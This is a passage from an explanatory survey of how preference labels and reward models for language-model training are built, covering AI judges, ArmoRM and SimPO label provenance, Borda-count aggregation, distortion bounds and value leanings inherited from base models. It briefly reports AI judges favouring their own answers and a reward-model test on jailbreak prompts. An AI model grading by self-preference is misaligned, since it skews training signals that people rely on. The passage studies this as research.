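Suppose a rubric for the panic prompt asks whether the answer acknowledges distress, offers a practical step and stays brief. The warm answer meets the first two criteria and the blunt answer meets the last two. With weights of 2, 1 and 1, the warm answer scores 0.75 and the blunt one 0.50. With weights of 1, 1 and 2, the scores swap. The criteria and weights are explicit, but the judge's interpretation of "acknowledges distress" is only implicit in its verdicts. When the model in training grades itself, as in DeepSeek's recipe, its existing preferences can influence its reward.

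Developers also reuse old rubrics with new judges. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) still uses UltraFeedback's 2023 grading prompt. Argilla's *clean existing dataset*, a guide to labelling software, uses a ready-made component for UltraFeedback's grading, with Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the judge, and invites readers to substitute any model they like. Two datasets graded with the same rubric can therefore reflect the leanings of different judges.

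Another recent approach is the generative reward model, which writes a critique before it gives a score. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that this approach failed when the researchers started from an ordinary instruction-tuned Llama model, so they switched to one trained to reason before answering. Liu and colleagues report that generative reward models are slower than models that share the same base model but output only a number, though they typically beat them on some reasoning tasks. An auditor can read the critique, but it may not be the real basis for the score.

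### Tracing one model's labels

SimPO is a preference optimisation method similar to DPO but without a reference model, and its open recipe is well documented. In *SimPO* (2024), Meng, Xia and Chen kept UltraFeedback's prompts but replaced its answers and labels for their instruction-tuned models. The policy, for example Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrote five answers to each prompt. PairRM, a small reward model, scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the training pair. PairRM compares answers two at a time and combines the results into a ranking, using a method from *LLM-Blender* (2023).

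The researchers later replaced PairRM with ArmoRM, Wang and colleagues' reward model. They tested the Llama policy on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. After a correction for length, the win rate rose from 44.7% to 53.7% with SimPO and from 40.3% to 48.2% with DPO. Changing the reward model thus mattered more than choosing between DPO and SimPO, which made a difference of 4 to 6 points, although the researchers also changed SimPO's settings between versions.

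ArmoRM computes its score in several steps. It predicts 19 separate ratings $r_i$, such as helpfulness, safety and code style, subtracts a penalty for wordiness from each, and takes a weighted average:

$$R(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x,y)-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbosity}}(x,y)\big),\qquad g_i(x)\ge 0,\quad \sum_i g_i(x)=1.$$

A small network sets the weights $g_i$ from the prompt alone, so both answers in a pair get the same weights. In principle, it can weight safety more heavily for a dangerous request than for a maths problem.

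ArmoRM's backbone is the reward model that Dong and colleagues trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the ten public datasets. Wang and colleagues froze this backbone and fitted the 19 ratings on eight datasets with about 585,000 rated answers. People rated only about 65,000 of these answers (11%), which came from HelpSteer, a dataset with 200 US annotators, and BeaverTails, a safety dataset. AI judges, mostly GPT-4, graded the rest, so 13 of the 19 ratings predict a machine's grade. Wang and colleagues explain that ArmoRM has separate helpfulness ratings from HelpSteer and UltraFeedback because different judges had followed different rubrics.

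The researchers found that most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so they set each $\lambda_i$ to make the adjusted rating uncorrelated with verbosity across UltraFeedback's answers. They then trained the weighting network on about a million pairs from ten preference datasets, roughly 60% of them labelled by AI.

| Step | Whose judgement enters | What nobody can recover from the published record |
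|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Meta's staff and whoever labelled for Meta | Who the annotators were and what Meta told them |
| Backbone reward model | Anthropic's crowd workers, Reddit voters, other annotators, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Most individual people's choices, and the preferences that shaped the GPT models |
| The 19 ratings | HelpSteer's and BeaverTails' annotators for 11% of answers, AI judges for the rest | Why a judge gave a particular grade |
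| Verbosity penalty | HelpSteer's annotators, and the researchers who chose to apply it | How much of the taste for longer answers was genuine |
| Weights on the ratings | People and AI judges behind ten preference datasets | Which dataset determined the weights for a given prompt |
| SimPO's training pairs | ArmoRM, choosing among the policy's own five answers | What anyone would have preferred outside those five |

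GPT-4 influenced several stages of this chain. Its grades from UltraFeedback helped train the backbone, five of the ratings and the weighting network. UltraFeedback then supplied the prompts for SimPO, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the finished model. Using PairRM does not avoid GPT-4's influence, because PairRM's page on Hugging Face (2023), a site that hosts models, lists UltraFeedback among its six training datasets. The recipe did do well in one test with people. A Gemma 2 model that Meng and colleagues trained on ArmoRM's labels rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes.

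Later users can easily lose track of this history. *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025) describes ArmoRM as learning "from human feedback". In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked several datasets with what they call an independent reward model. But it was Dong and colleagues' model, whose training data included both UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. It gave the "chosen" answer the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs in those two datasets and two others. A second model gave broadly similar results, but disagreement between reward models can't show which label people would have chosen.

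Human labels can also lack information about how they were produced. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026) audited a safety dataset with 11,088 distinct question-answer pairs and found conflicting labels on 3,075 of them. The dataset does not specify how many evaluators judged each pair or why their labels conflicted.

### How often AI judges agree with people

On general requests, AI judges agree with individual people about as often as people agree with each other. Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60% of the time, while two students agreed with each other about 56% of the time. Random choice would produce 33% agreement. GPT-4 agreed with the students' majority vote 68.6% of the time.

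Similar averages can hide disagreement about particular kinds of request. The researchers also had GPT-4 and the students compare the tuned model with rivals on three benchmarks. GPT-4 gave it an average win rate of 67.3% and the students gave it 64.3%, but the students' figure was 11 points higher than GPT-4's on one benchmark and 15 points lower on another. GPT-4 was also judging a model trained partly on GPT-4's grades.

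How often an AI judge agrees with people depends heavily on the question. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) had a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, classify whether an answer favoured a privileged group, a marginalised group or neither. It matched a human annotator on 98.8% of 720 items. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two judges decided whether answers fitted a documented cultural norm and agreed with annotators about 86% of the time. The judges were stricter, accepting about 49% of answers while people accepted 59%. Both tasks gave the judge a fairly definite standard. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) had a judge compare answers on criteria that included a vaguer one, to do with persona. On that criterion, the judge agreed with people 47% of the time, while people agreed with each other 58% of the time. Across all criteria, both figures were 65%.

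Few of these comparisons show which people a judge agrees with. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) found similar agreement in English, Korean and Chinese, but with only one annotator per language. *Jury Duty* (2026) tested judges of images and text on items where people in the US and people in China each agreed among themselves but the two groups disagreed with each other. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The best model reached 0.27 with the Chinese group, which it matched better than the US group, while agreement between the two groups was below zero. A single figure for "agreement with humans" would hide the fact that the judge agreed more with one group than the other.

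In other studies, judges lean towards well-represented groups. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that judges tend to match White, college-educated annotators when the prompt contains no demographic profile. Adding a profile brought the judges closer to some groups but further from others, especially minorities, so telling a judge to answer as a member of the target group does not reliably fix the problem. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asked models and people what counts as reasonable in legal settings. The models answered more like older, White, male and more educated respondents, though the differences were small.

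### Style, length and self-preference

Cui and colleagues warn that AI judges can favour an answer for its position, length or style. A judge may also favour its own writing. In a 2023 comparison, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and an early Claude model about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers considered their data too limited to establish a bias. Self-preference matters for UltraFeedback because GPT-4 wrote some of the answers it graded.

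*The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that style influences training. The researchers trained a small add-on for two Gemma 2 models, using SimPO on UltraFeedback with ArmoRM's labels. The add-on strengthened or weakened interpretable features inside the models. The researchers then switched off its changes to one group of features at a time. In the smaller model, this raised the training loss from 2.58 to 5.12 for style features, such as lists and punctuation, but only to 2.63 for features related to ethics, safety and honesty. In the larger model, the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 for style features and to 2.67 for the ethics, safety and honesty features.

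Formatting therefore probably accounts for a good part of the difference between ArmoRM's winning and losing responses. The size of that part is less clear, because the add-on worked at only one layer and wiped out the larger model's ability to solve maths problems. Ordinary training may rely less on style.

### When an AI label is good enough

The case for AI labels is stronger than their source might suggest. They cost little, and a developer can publish the labelling model's instructions and apply them to every answer. They also predict human choices reasonably well. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model only on UltraFeedback, an AI-labelled dataset, and it predicted 66.8% of human choices across four test datasets. Adding human-labelled data raised this to 71.0%, partly because three of the four test datasets also supplied training data. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own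 crowd workers less often than either figure.

The main weakness is that more labels from one judge don't correct its leaning. Suppose a judge's grades differ from the target group's by a constant amount $b$, plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Averaging $n$ grades of an answer leaves an expected squared error of

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

A large $n$ removes the noise but not $b^2$. If human annotators' leanings vary independently, their differences also average out, leaving only the leaning that the whole pool shares. That shared leaning can also be large, for example when a company has screened annotators for agreement with its own staff. Human annotators are an advantage only if the pool is varied or comes from the target group.

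A deployer can therefore reasonably use an AI judge when the criterion is specific enough to check against the text, such as whether an answer follows an instruction or takes a side. For questions of tone, faith or bluntness, the deployer needs labels from the target group, at least on a sample large enough to reveal the judge's leaning. A dataset's publisher can help by naming the judge and its version, publishing its instructions and, as *Jury Duty* recommends, reporting its agreement with each group of people separately. Without those details, a deployer can't tell whether any person preferred the answers labeled as preferred.

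## How conflicting choices become one score

A reward model gives each answer one number, even when the annotators wanted different things. With only two answers to a prompt, the difference between their scores can match any split of the votes, but it can't show what caused the split. Equal scores can result when no annotator has a preference, or when half strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other.

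With a third answer, there are three pairs, each with its own split, but the three scores have only two independent differences. Usually no set of scores fits all three splits, so training produces a compromise.

### Ranking by average win rate

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but that the reward model never receives, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they followed. They proved that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the other answers. The name comes from an 18th-century voting rule.

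Suppose the panic prompt has three candidate answers. A is warm, B is blunt and C is a curt list of tasks. Sixty percent of the annotators rank them A, B, C. The other 40% find warmth cloying and rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (warm) | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| B (blunt) | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.31 |
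| C (curt) | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

Annotators prefer A to B and A to C by 60% to 40%, yet B gets the highest score because everyone prefers B to C. With these scores, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 40% do. It also predicts that 82% prefer B to C, when all of them do, and that 78% prefer A to C, when only 60% do. For each answer, these errors cancel out, so the predicted average win rate is correct.

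This follows from the training loss. At its minimum, a tiny change to any one score makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to $r(y)$ is zero. That gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y\succ y')\big],$$

where $y'$ is a randomly drawn candidate, $P(y\succ y')$ is the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to it, and an answer drawn against itself counts as half a win. The right-hand side is the Borda count. The left-hand side is the average win rate that the scores predict, which is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every answer. A higher Borda count therefore always means a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

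The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn answers and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real projects have a few labels per prompt and use one network to score every prompt, so their scores only approximate Borda count.

### The result depends on which answers were compared

If the developer removes C from the example, A beats B 60 to 40 and scores 0.41 higher, although no annotator has changed their mind. A also scores higher than B if C stays but fills less than a fifth of the places in the comparisons.

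Paraphrases can have the same effect. Suppose the policy writes the warm answer in four wordings that annotators like equally, alongside one B and one C. Each warm version wins 54% of its comparisons on average and B wins 52%, so the warm answer ranks first. Halpern and colleagues consider this a natural problem for language models, which tend to produce many near-copies of one answer. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others, but the developer has to decide what counts as similar.

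Labelling instructions and recruitment therefore don't fully determine which responses a reward model scores higher. Two developers could hire the same annotators, collect unlimited labels and still get opposite rankings of A and B, because their models generated different alternatives for the annotators to compare with A and B.

### Other voting rules

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. In the example, A wins both of its votes, so a reward model trained on those labels would put A first. Halpern and colleagues point out that this amounts to a different voting rule, Copeland's, which counts how many rivals an answer beats. Majority voting also measurably changed toxicity in Ali and colleagues' experiment, so it does more than clean the data.

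It isn't obvious that A should win, because 40% of annotators put it last, while B is everyone's first or second choice. Borda count rewards such broad acceptability, though Halpern and colleagues report the standard complaint that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones. A developer might reasonably choose A for a counselling service and B for a general-purpose chatbot, but most developers never explicitly choose between the rules.

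Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their preferences, also tests voting rules against axioms, properties a good rule should have. Borda count fails some of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it can reward dishonest voting. If the 60% who like warmth pretended to prefer the curt answer to the blunt one, B's average win rate would fall from 0.7 to 0.4 and A would win with 0.6. Paid annotators with no stake in the model probably have little reason to do this, but an organised group of volunteers might.

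Another axiom, unanimity, requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer scores higher. Borda count satisfies this, but a trained reward model may not. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that unanimity can fail in models that compute a score as a weighted sum of fixed features. Training fits one set of weights to all the comparisons, and the best overall fit can get a unanimous pair wrong. Later work extended the proof to richer models. These results show that such failures can happen but don't show that they are common.

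### How strongly people feel

Another way to judge a ranking is by average utility, or how much each answer is worth to people on average. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends this standard using widely accepted axioms, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* finds that average reward across user types is the best target when everyone gets the same policy. But estimating that average requires extra information about the annotators.

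Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate why with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 units to the 20% who need it and −1 unit to everyone else, who find it annoying. Its average value is $0.2\times 10-0.8\times 1=1.2$ units, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so preference training makes the chatbot mention it less. If the information were worth only 0.1 units to those who need it, the average would be −0.78. If everyone always picked the answer they preferred, the labels would be the same in both cases, so no training method could tell the cases apart.

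Disagreement doesn't always cause this problem. The researchers proved that Borda count ranks answers by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Ordinary carelessness may come close to meeting this condition, but the Pell Grant case doesn't, because low-income students differ from the others on one particular kind of answer.

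Giving more weight to strong feelings could let a few people with extreme views outweigh everyone else, a risk that Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge. A deployer that cares about average utility also needs to decide whether one person's strong preference is comparable with another's.

Better data would help. According to Halpern and colleagues, a developer can, under certain conditions, identify the types of people in a population from two comparisons per annotator, but not from one. This works only if the developer records which annotator made each choice. The time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

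Reweighting existing data may also help. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that RLHF balances the effects on average utility only across all its training sources combined. Giving one source more weight could still make people better or worse off, depending on the source.

### Estimating a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own proposal, distributional preference learning, replaces an answer's single score with a range of possible scores. In one version, the reward model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer. The probability that the first answer wins is then

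$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version divides the scale into fixed steps and predicts a probability for each. Training uses the same labels as before. A large spread suggests that something missing from the data, such as the annotator's identity, affects how people judge the answer.

For a whole dataset, the researchers calculated the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explain:

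$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\mathbb{E}[s^2]}.$$

They tested the method on HH-RLHF's helpfulness and harmlessness labels, without including in the reward model's input which was which. With the mean-and-deviation version, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 on the two combined. The version with fixed steps gave lower figures but the same pattern. The lower $r^2$ on the combined labels shows that the method detected their conflicting standards.

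The researchers then scored pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into doing something harmful. In each pair, one answer was safe and the other complied with the harmful request. The results below for a spread of scores come from the version with fixed steps.

| Labels and scoring method | Harmful answer scores higher | Agreement with helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
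| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of the spread | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, low end of the spread | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking answers by the low end of their estimated range of scores (the 1st percentile), which penalises an answer that is excellent by one standard and terrible by another. Estimating a range didn't help by itself, and using its average did worse than a single score. Ranking by the low end is sensible for dangerous requests, but for tone or faith it would probably favour inoffensive answers, because a small group's strong dislike could give any other kind a low score. The researchers tested only how the reward models ranked answers, and did not train a chatbot on the new scores.

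Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that labels on pairs also can't determine the absolute size of a spread, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. This rescaling doesn't affect $r^2$, which is a ratio. To determine the size, they add two coarse labels per answer, one for whether its quality is above a low bar and one for whether it is above a high bar. This improved reward models on four datasets with split votes, but the extra labels came from other reward models or AI judges, so those models' leanings may have affected the estimated spreads.

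### How much average utility training can lose

People choose less consistently between answers they like about equally, so the labels do contain some information about strength of feeling. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average utility a developer can still lose. They assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma\big(k(u(y_1)-u(y_2))\big)$. The constant $k$ sets how reliably choices follow utilities, and it is the same for everyone. (The paper writes it as β, but it is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.)

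A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces, in the worst case over all possible populations:

$$\text{distortion}=\sup_{\text{populations}}\frac{\max_{\pi}\,\text{average utility of }\pi}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}.$$

A distortion of 1 means no loss. The researchers assume unlimited comparisons and consider one prompt at a time. When training limits how far the policy can move from the reference model, the same limit applies to the best policy.

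Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose $k=5$ and 20% of people get a utility of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other. The remaining 80% get nothing from A and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority nearly always chooses A, and the majority chooses it about 38% of the time because they don't care much. A therefore wins half of its comparisons, as does every other answer, and the labels give no sign that A is special. Yet A's average utility is 0.20 and that of the others is 0.08. Gölz and colleagues turn this kind of example into a general bound. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

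$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

when there are many possible answers. This is 1.08 for $k=1$, about 2.5 for $k=5$ and about 5 for $k=10$.

A game-based method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. Instead of scoring answers, it searches for a policy whose answers people prefer to any other policy's at least half the time on average. In the earlier example with three answers, and with no limit on how far the policy can move, the resulting policy always gives answer A. If the majority preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the policy would give each answer some of the time.

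| Method | Worst-case distortion with no limit on movement from the reference model | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between about $k$ and the order of $k^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $k$ |
| Nash learning | About $k/2$ | About $k/2$ |
| Lower bound for any method, with one comparison per person | About $k/2$ | About $k/2$ |

These figures are for large $k$. The exponential result comes from an example with three answers, in which almost all the labels compare a or b with c, but the reference model hardly ever writes c. The policy can't move far enough from the reference model to write c often, so it mostly writes a or b. Most people get a little utility from a and none from b, and about 73% of direct choices between the two would favour a. However, a tiny minority gets a lot of utility from b, which gives b slightly more wins against c. The scores of a and b depend almost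 entirely on how often each beats c, so RLHF favours b, although a has a far higher average utility.

In 2026, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, replied that RLHF is "a decent utilitarian aligner". Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The reply attributes the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers in the preference data and those the reference model writes. It studies RLHF with clipped rewards, where the developer caps the scores. In a representative case, the distortion is then of order $kB$, where $B$ is an upper bound on the logarithm of how much more or less common an answer is in the data than in the reference model's output. When the two match, the distortion is of order $k$, the best possible up to a constant factor. The 2026 paper concludes that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

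The two papers are mathematically consistent. Gölz and colleagues had explicitly left the matched case open, and a constant factor still leaves room for Nash learning to do better. The papers differ mainly in what they conclude from the exponential loss, which the first treats as a weakness of the reward-based approach and the reply attributes to badly matched data. The reply seems more useful to a developer because data is easier to change than a training method, though its result also involves clipping.

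By this standard, labelling the policy's own answers, as Meng and colleagues did for SimPO, is safer than reusing answers from 17 other models, as in UltraFeedback. This conflicts somewhat with Zhang and colleagues' advice to show annotators answers that the model rarely writes. But their method made traditional answers only about four times as common, a log ratio of $\log 4 \approx 1.4$, so the mismatch may be small if we compare kinds of answer rather than exact wordings.

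All these bounds describe worst cases, and ordinary losses may be much smaller. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) simulated comparisons from people's ratings of four coffees and used other ratings to measure the loss. For the worst-off group, the average distortion was 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.08 with a method that could serve groups differently. Choosing a coffee is much simpler than answering an open-ended prompt, but the test at least measures utility from real ratings.

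### Errors and differences in values

The Bradley-Terry loss treats a careless click and a sincere minority view the same way. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that developers too often assume disagreement comes from carelessness. Their example is the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963. A reward model that favours one date penalises an answer that makes sense to many Malaysians.

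In one study, 20 Malaysian participants judged AI answers to prompts about matters such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers, each written by a different AI model. Three of the participants judged whether each answer was acceptable and explained why, and they could accept as many as they liked. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the three had two or more accepted answers in common, so picking a single winner would discard answers they also found acceptable.

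That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of the answers. If they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The researchers checked for indiscriminate acceptance and found that people who accepted more answers were no less likely to agree with the majority. But the check is weak because it had only 20 participants and counted each person's own vote towards the majority.

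Participants accepted more than one answer in 70% of their judgements, whereas a forced choice would have recorded a single winner each time. For example, on a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted practical advice about office norms. Two also accepted an answer about the tension between national identity and business communication, writing that it explained why the issue was sensitive. Some of the apparent disagreement in preference datasets may therefore come from people who would have been happy with either answer.

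A developer can separate these cases by collecting slightly different labels. Showing some pairs to the same annotator twice reveals how often people change their minds, which is mostly noise. Asking whether each answer is acceptable distinguishes a mild preference from a real objection. If two annotators stick to opposite choices and each rejects the other's answer, more labels won't resolve the conflict. An expert can settle it if it concerns a fact, since one annotator may be wrong, but if it concerns tone or faith, the developer has to decide whose preference the score should follow.

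## What a reward model inherits from its base model

Preference labels cover only a tiny fraction of the prompts and answers that a reward model has to score, however a developer collects and merges them. For the rest, the score depends on how the network generalises, which depends partly on its base model.

A reward model is usually an instruction-tuned language model with a new last layer that outputs the score. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, write the score as

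$$r(x,y)=w^\top h(x,y),$$

where $h$ is the list of numbers with which the network represents the prompt and answer, and $w$ holds the weights of the new layer. The new weights start out arbitrary, so the first scores mean nothing. But $h$ already reflects what the model learned from pretraining and earlier tuning, including which answers resemble each other.

Suppose, for simplicity, that training changes only $w$. One training step on a labelled pair then changes the score of any other answer $y'$, to any prompt $x'$, by

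$$\eta\,(1-p)\,\big(h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big)^\top h(x',y'),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula already gave the winner and $\eta$ is the step size. A label for the warm answer to the panic prompt therefore raises the scores of answers that the base model represents as more like the warm answer than the blunt one. If one base model represents warmth much as it represents friendship, and another much as it represents encouragement to succeed, the same label will favour different answers elsewhere. In practice training changes $h$ too, but the base model sets where it starts.

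The choice of base model strongly affects ordinary accuracy. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 base models on the same preference data and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs in which the better answer is labelled. Replacing a Llama 3 model with the best alternative of similar size improved the score by 3% to 14%. On the safety questions, a reward model built on the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.7%, and one built on Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 84.6%. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also reports that abilities from a base model's post-training appear to carry over to the reward model. So the people who labelled data for Meta can influence a reward model whose own developer never used their labels.

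### Scoring every possible word

Accuracy tests don't show which values a reward model favours when no answer is wrong. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* by having reward models score every token (a word or piece of a word) in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens, and Google's open model Gemma 2 has about 256,000. This method, called exhaustive token search, finds the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers with certainty. It is impractical for longer answers, since Llama 3 has over 16 billion possible two-token answers.

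The researchers tested ten open reward models that ranked high on RewardBench, six built on Llama 3 models and four on Gemma 2. The six included ArmoRM, which supplied SimPO's labels. Two models from the same developer scored words very differently. The Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to "love", "felicity" and "wonder", and its lowest mostly to slurs and words for violence. The Llama-based one scored "freedom" highest, also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery", and gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code.

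When the ten models ranked over 7,000 topics from Wikipedia, the average correlation between two models (Kendall's tau) was 0.55, which means they put about 78% of pairs in the same order. Models with the same base model tended to produce more similar rankings, and this factor alone explained about 27% of the variation in similarity. But a model's place on the RewardBench leaderboard explained far more, and the base model had only a small effect after accounting for it. The two factors overlap, since three of the four Gemma-based models were in the top five. Ten models are too few to separate them.

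When the researchers also asked for the "worst thing ever", many tokens scored low on both questions, and a few noncommittal ones, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored high on both. The rankings would have roughly reversed if the reward models had treated the questions as opposites. On average, scores separated positive words more finely when the question was positive, and negative words more finely when it was negative, though only five of the ten models showed the second effect. Common words also tended to score higher. After the researchers controlled for how positive a word was, this held for between two and eight of the ten models, depending on the question. They suspect this tendency comes from the base model, which learned in pretraining to give common words high probabilities.

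The reward models scored some names for identity groups very low. The researchers compared the models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two Wikipedia topics and choose which they rank higher. The site's 12,515 users ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The users are volunteers and probably not representative, but that could hardly explain such a large difference.

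In a separate search for low-scoring answers, one of the Gemma-based models gave "Jews" some of its lowest scores on both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. If the scores reflected hostility to the group, the word should have scored high on the second question. The low scores on both suggest that training penalised any mention of the group. Christian and colleagues think this may be a side effect of harmlessness labels, since names of minorities often appear in answers that annotators reject. They didn't test this explanation, but it is consistent with both Llama-based and Gemma-based models giving such terms low scores.

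*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found a similar problem in longer answers, where the reward models that most strongly avoid stereotypes also score irrelevant answers above coherent stereotypical ones.

### Agency and communion

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same team, measured the "love" and "freedom" difference more systematically on the same ten reward models. The team used a dictionary built by psychologists around two broad kinds of value: agency, which covers individual goals with words such as "success", "skills" and "freedom", and communion, which covers relationships with words such as "love", "family" and "friends". The models scored 263 of these words as answers to 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst. The prompts all reworded one question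 or its opposite, so they test whether the result survives small changes in phrasing but not whether it holds on other topics.

Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did as answers to the positive prompts, and ranked communion words lower. The negative prompts reversed both differences, as they should if the rankings reflect values and not just a tendency to score certain words highly. The effect size, Cohen's $d$, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and it was between 0.40 and 0.43. If ranks were normally distributed, a $d$ of 0.4 would mean that a random result from the higher-ranking family would rank above one from the other about 61% of the time.

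Llama-based models favor agency words only in comparison with Gemma-based models. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens of a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those of a Llama-based model included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. In the 2025 results, "freedom" was the top answer for only one of the six Llama-based models, and some form of "love" was the top answer for four.

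A second dictionary, which covers five moral themes, gave less clear results. On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference in care reversed on the negative prompts. The differences in authority, loyalty and sanctity did not, so they may have more to do with vocabulary than with values.

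Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based model has more than 8 billion. This comparison therefore can't separate the effect of model family from that of size.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

Christian and colleagues then compared the probabilities that two language models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, give to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. The instruction-tuned versions differed in the same direction as the reward models, and so did the versions that had only been pretrained.

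They also scored words by the log of the ratio between two models' probabilities, which is DPO's implicit score with one model treated as the tuned version of the other. The raw ratio is misleading for words that neither model would ever write, since a change from one in a trillion to one in a billion looks enormous. The researchers therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p),$$

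where $p$ is the word's probability under the first model and $q$ its probability under the second. To check the measure, they tuned a Gemma model to answer with ten words related to authority, such as "duty" and "obedience", and found that the measure recovered all ten.

In a comparison going from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest among the more than 85,000 tokens the two models share, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size. Size is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the families.

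These results make it likely that the leaning comes from the base models. The evidence that it starts in pretraining rather than instruction tuning is weaker, because it comes from one pair of small models. Nobody has yet tested whether changing the pretraining text changes the leaning.

### How much preference data it takes to remove a leaning

To isolate the effect of the base model, the researchers trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. They trained one pair on the 77,000 comparisons in the Skywork dataset, and others on samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection, Unified Feedback. Each training run made two passes through its data.

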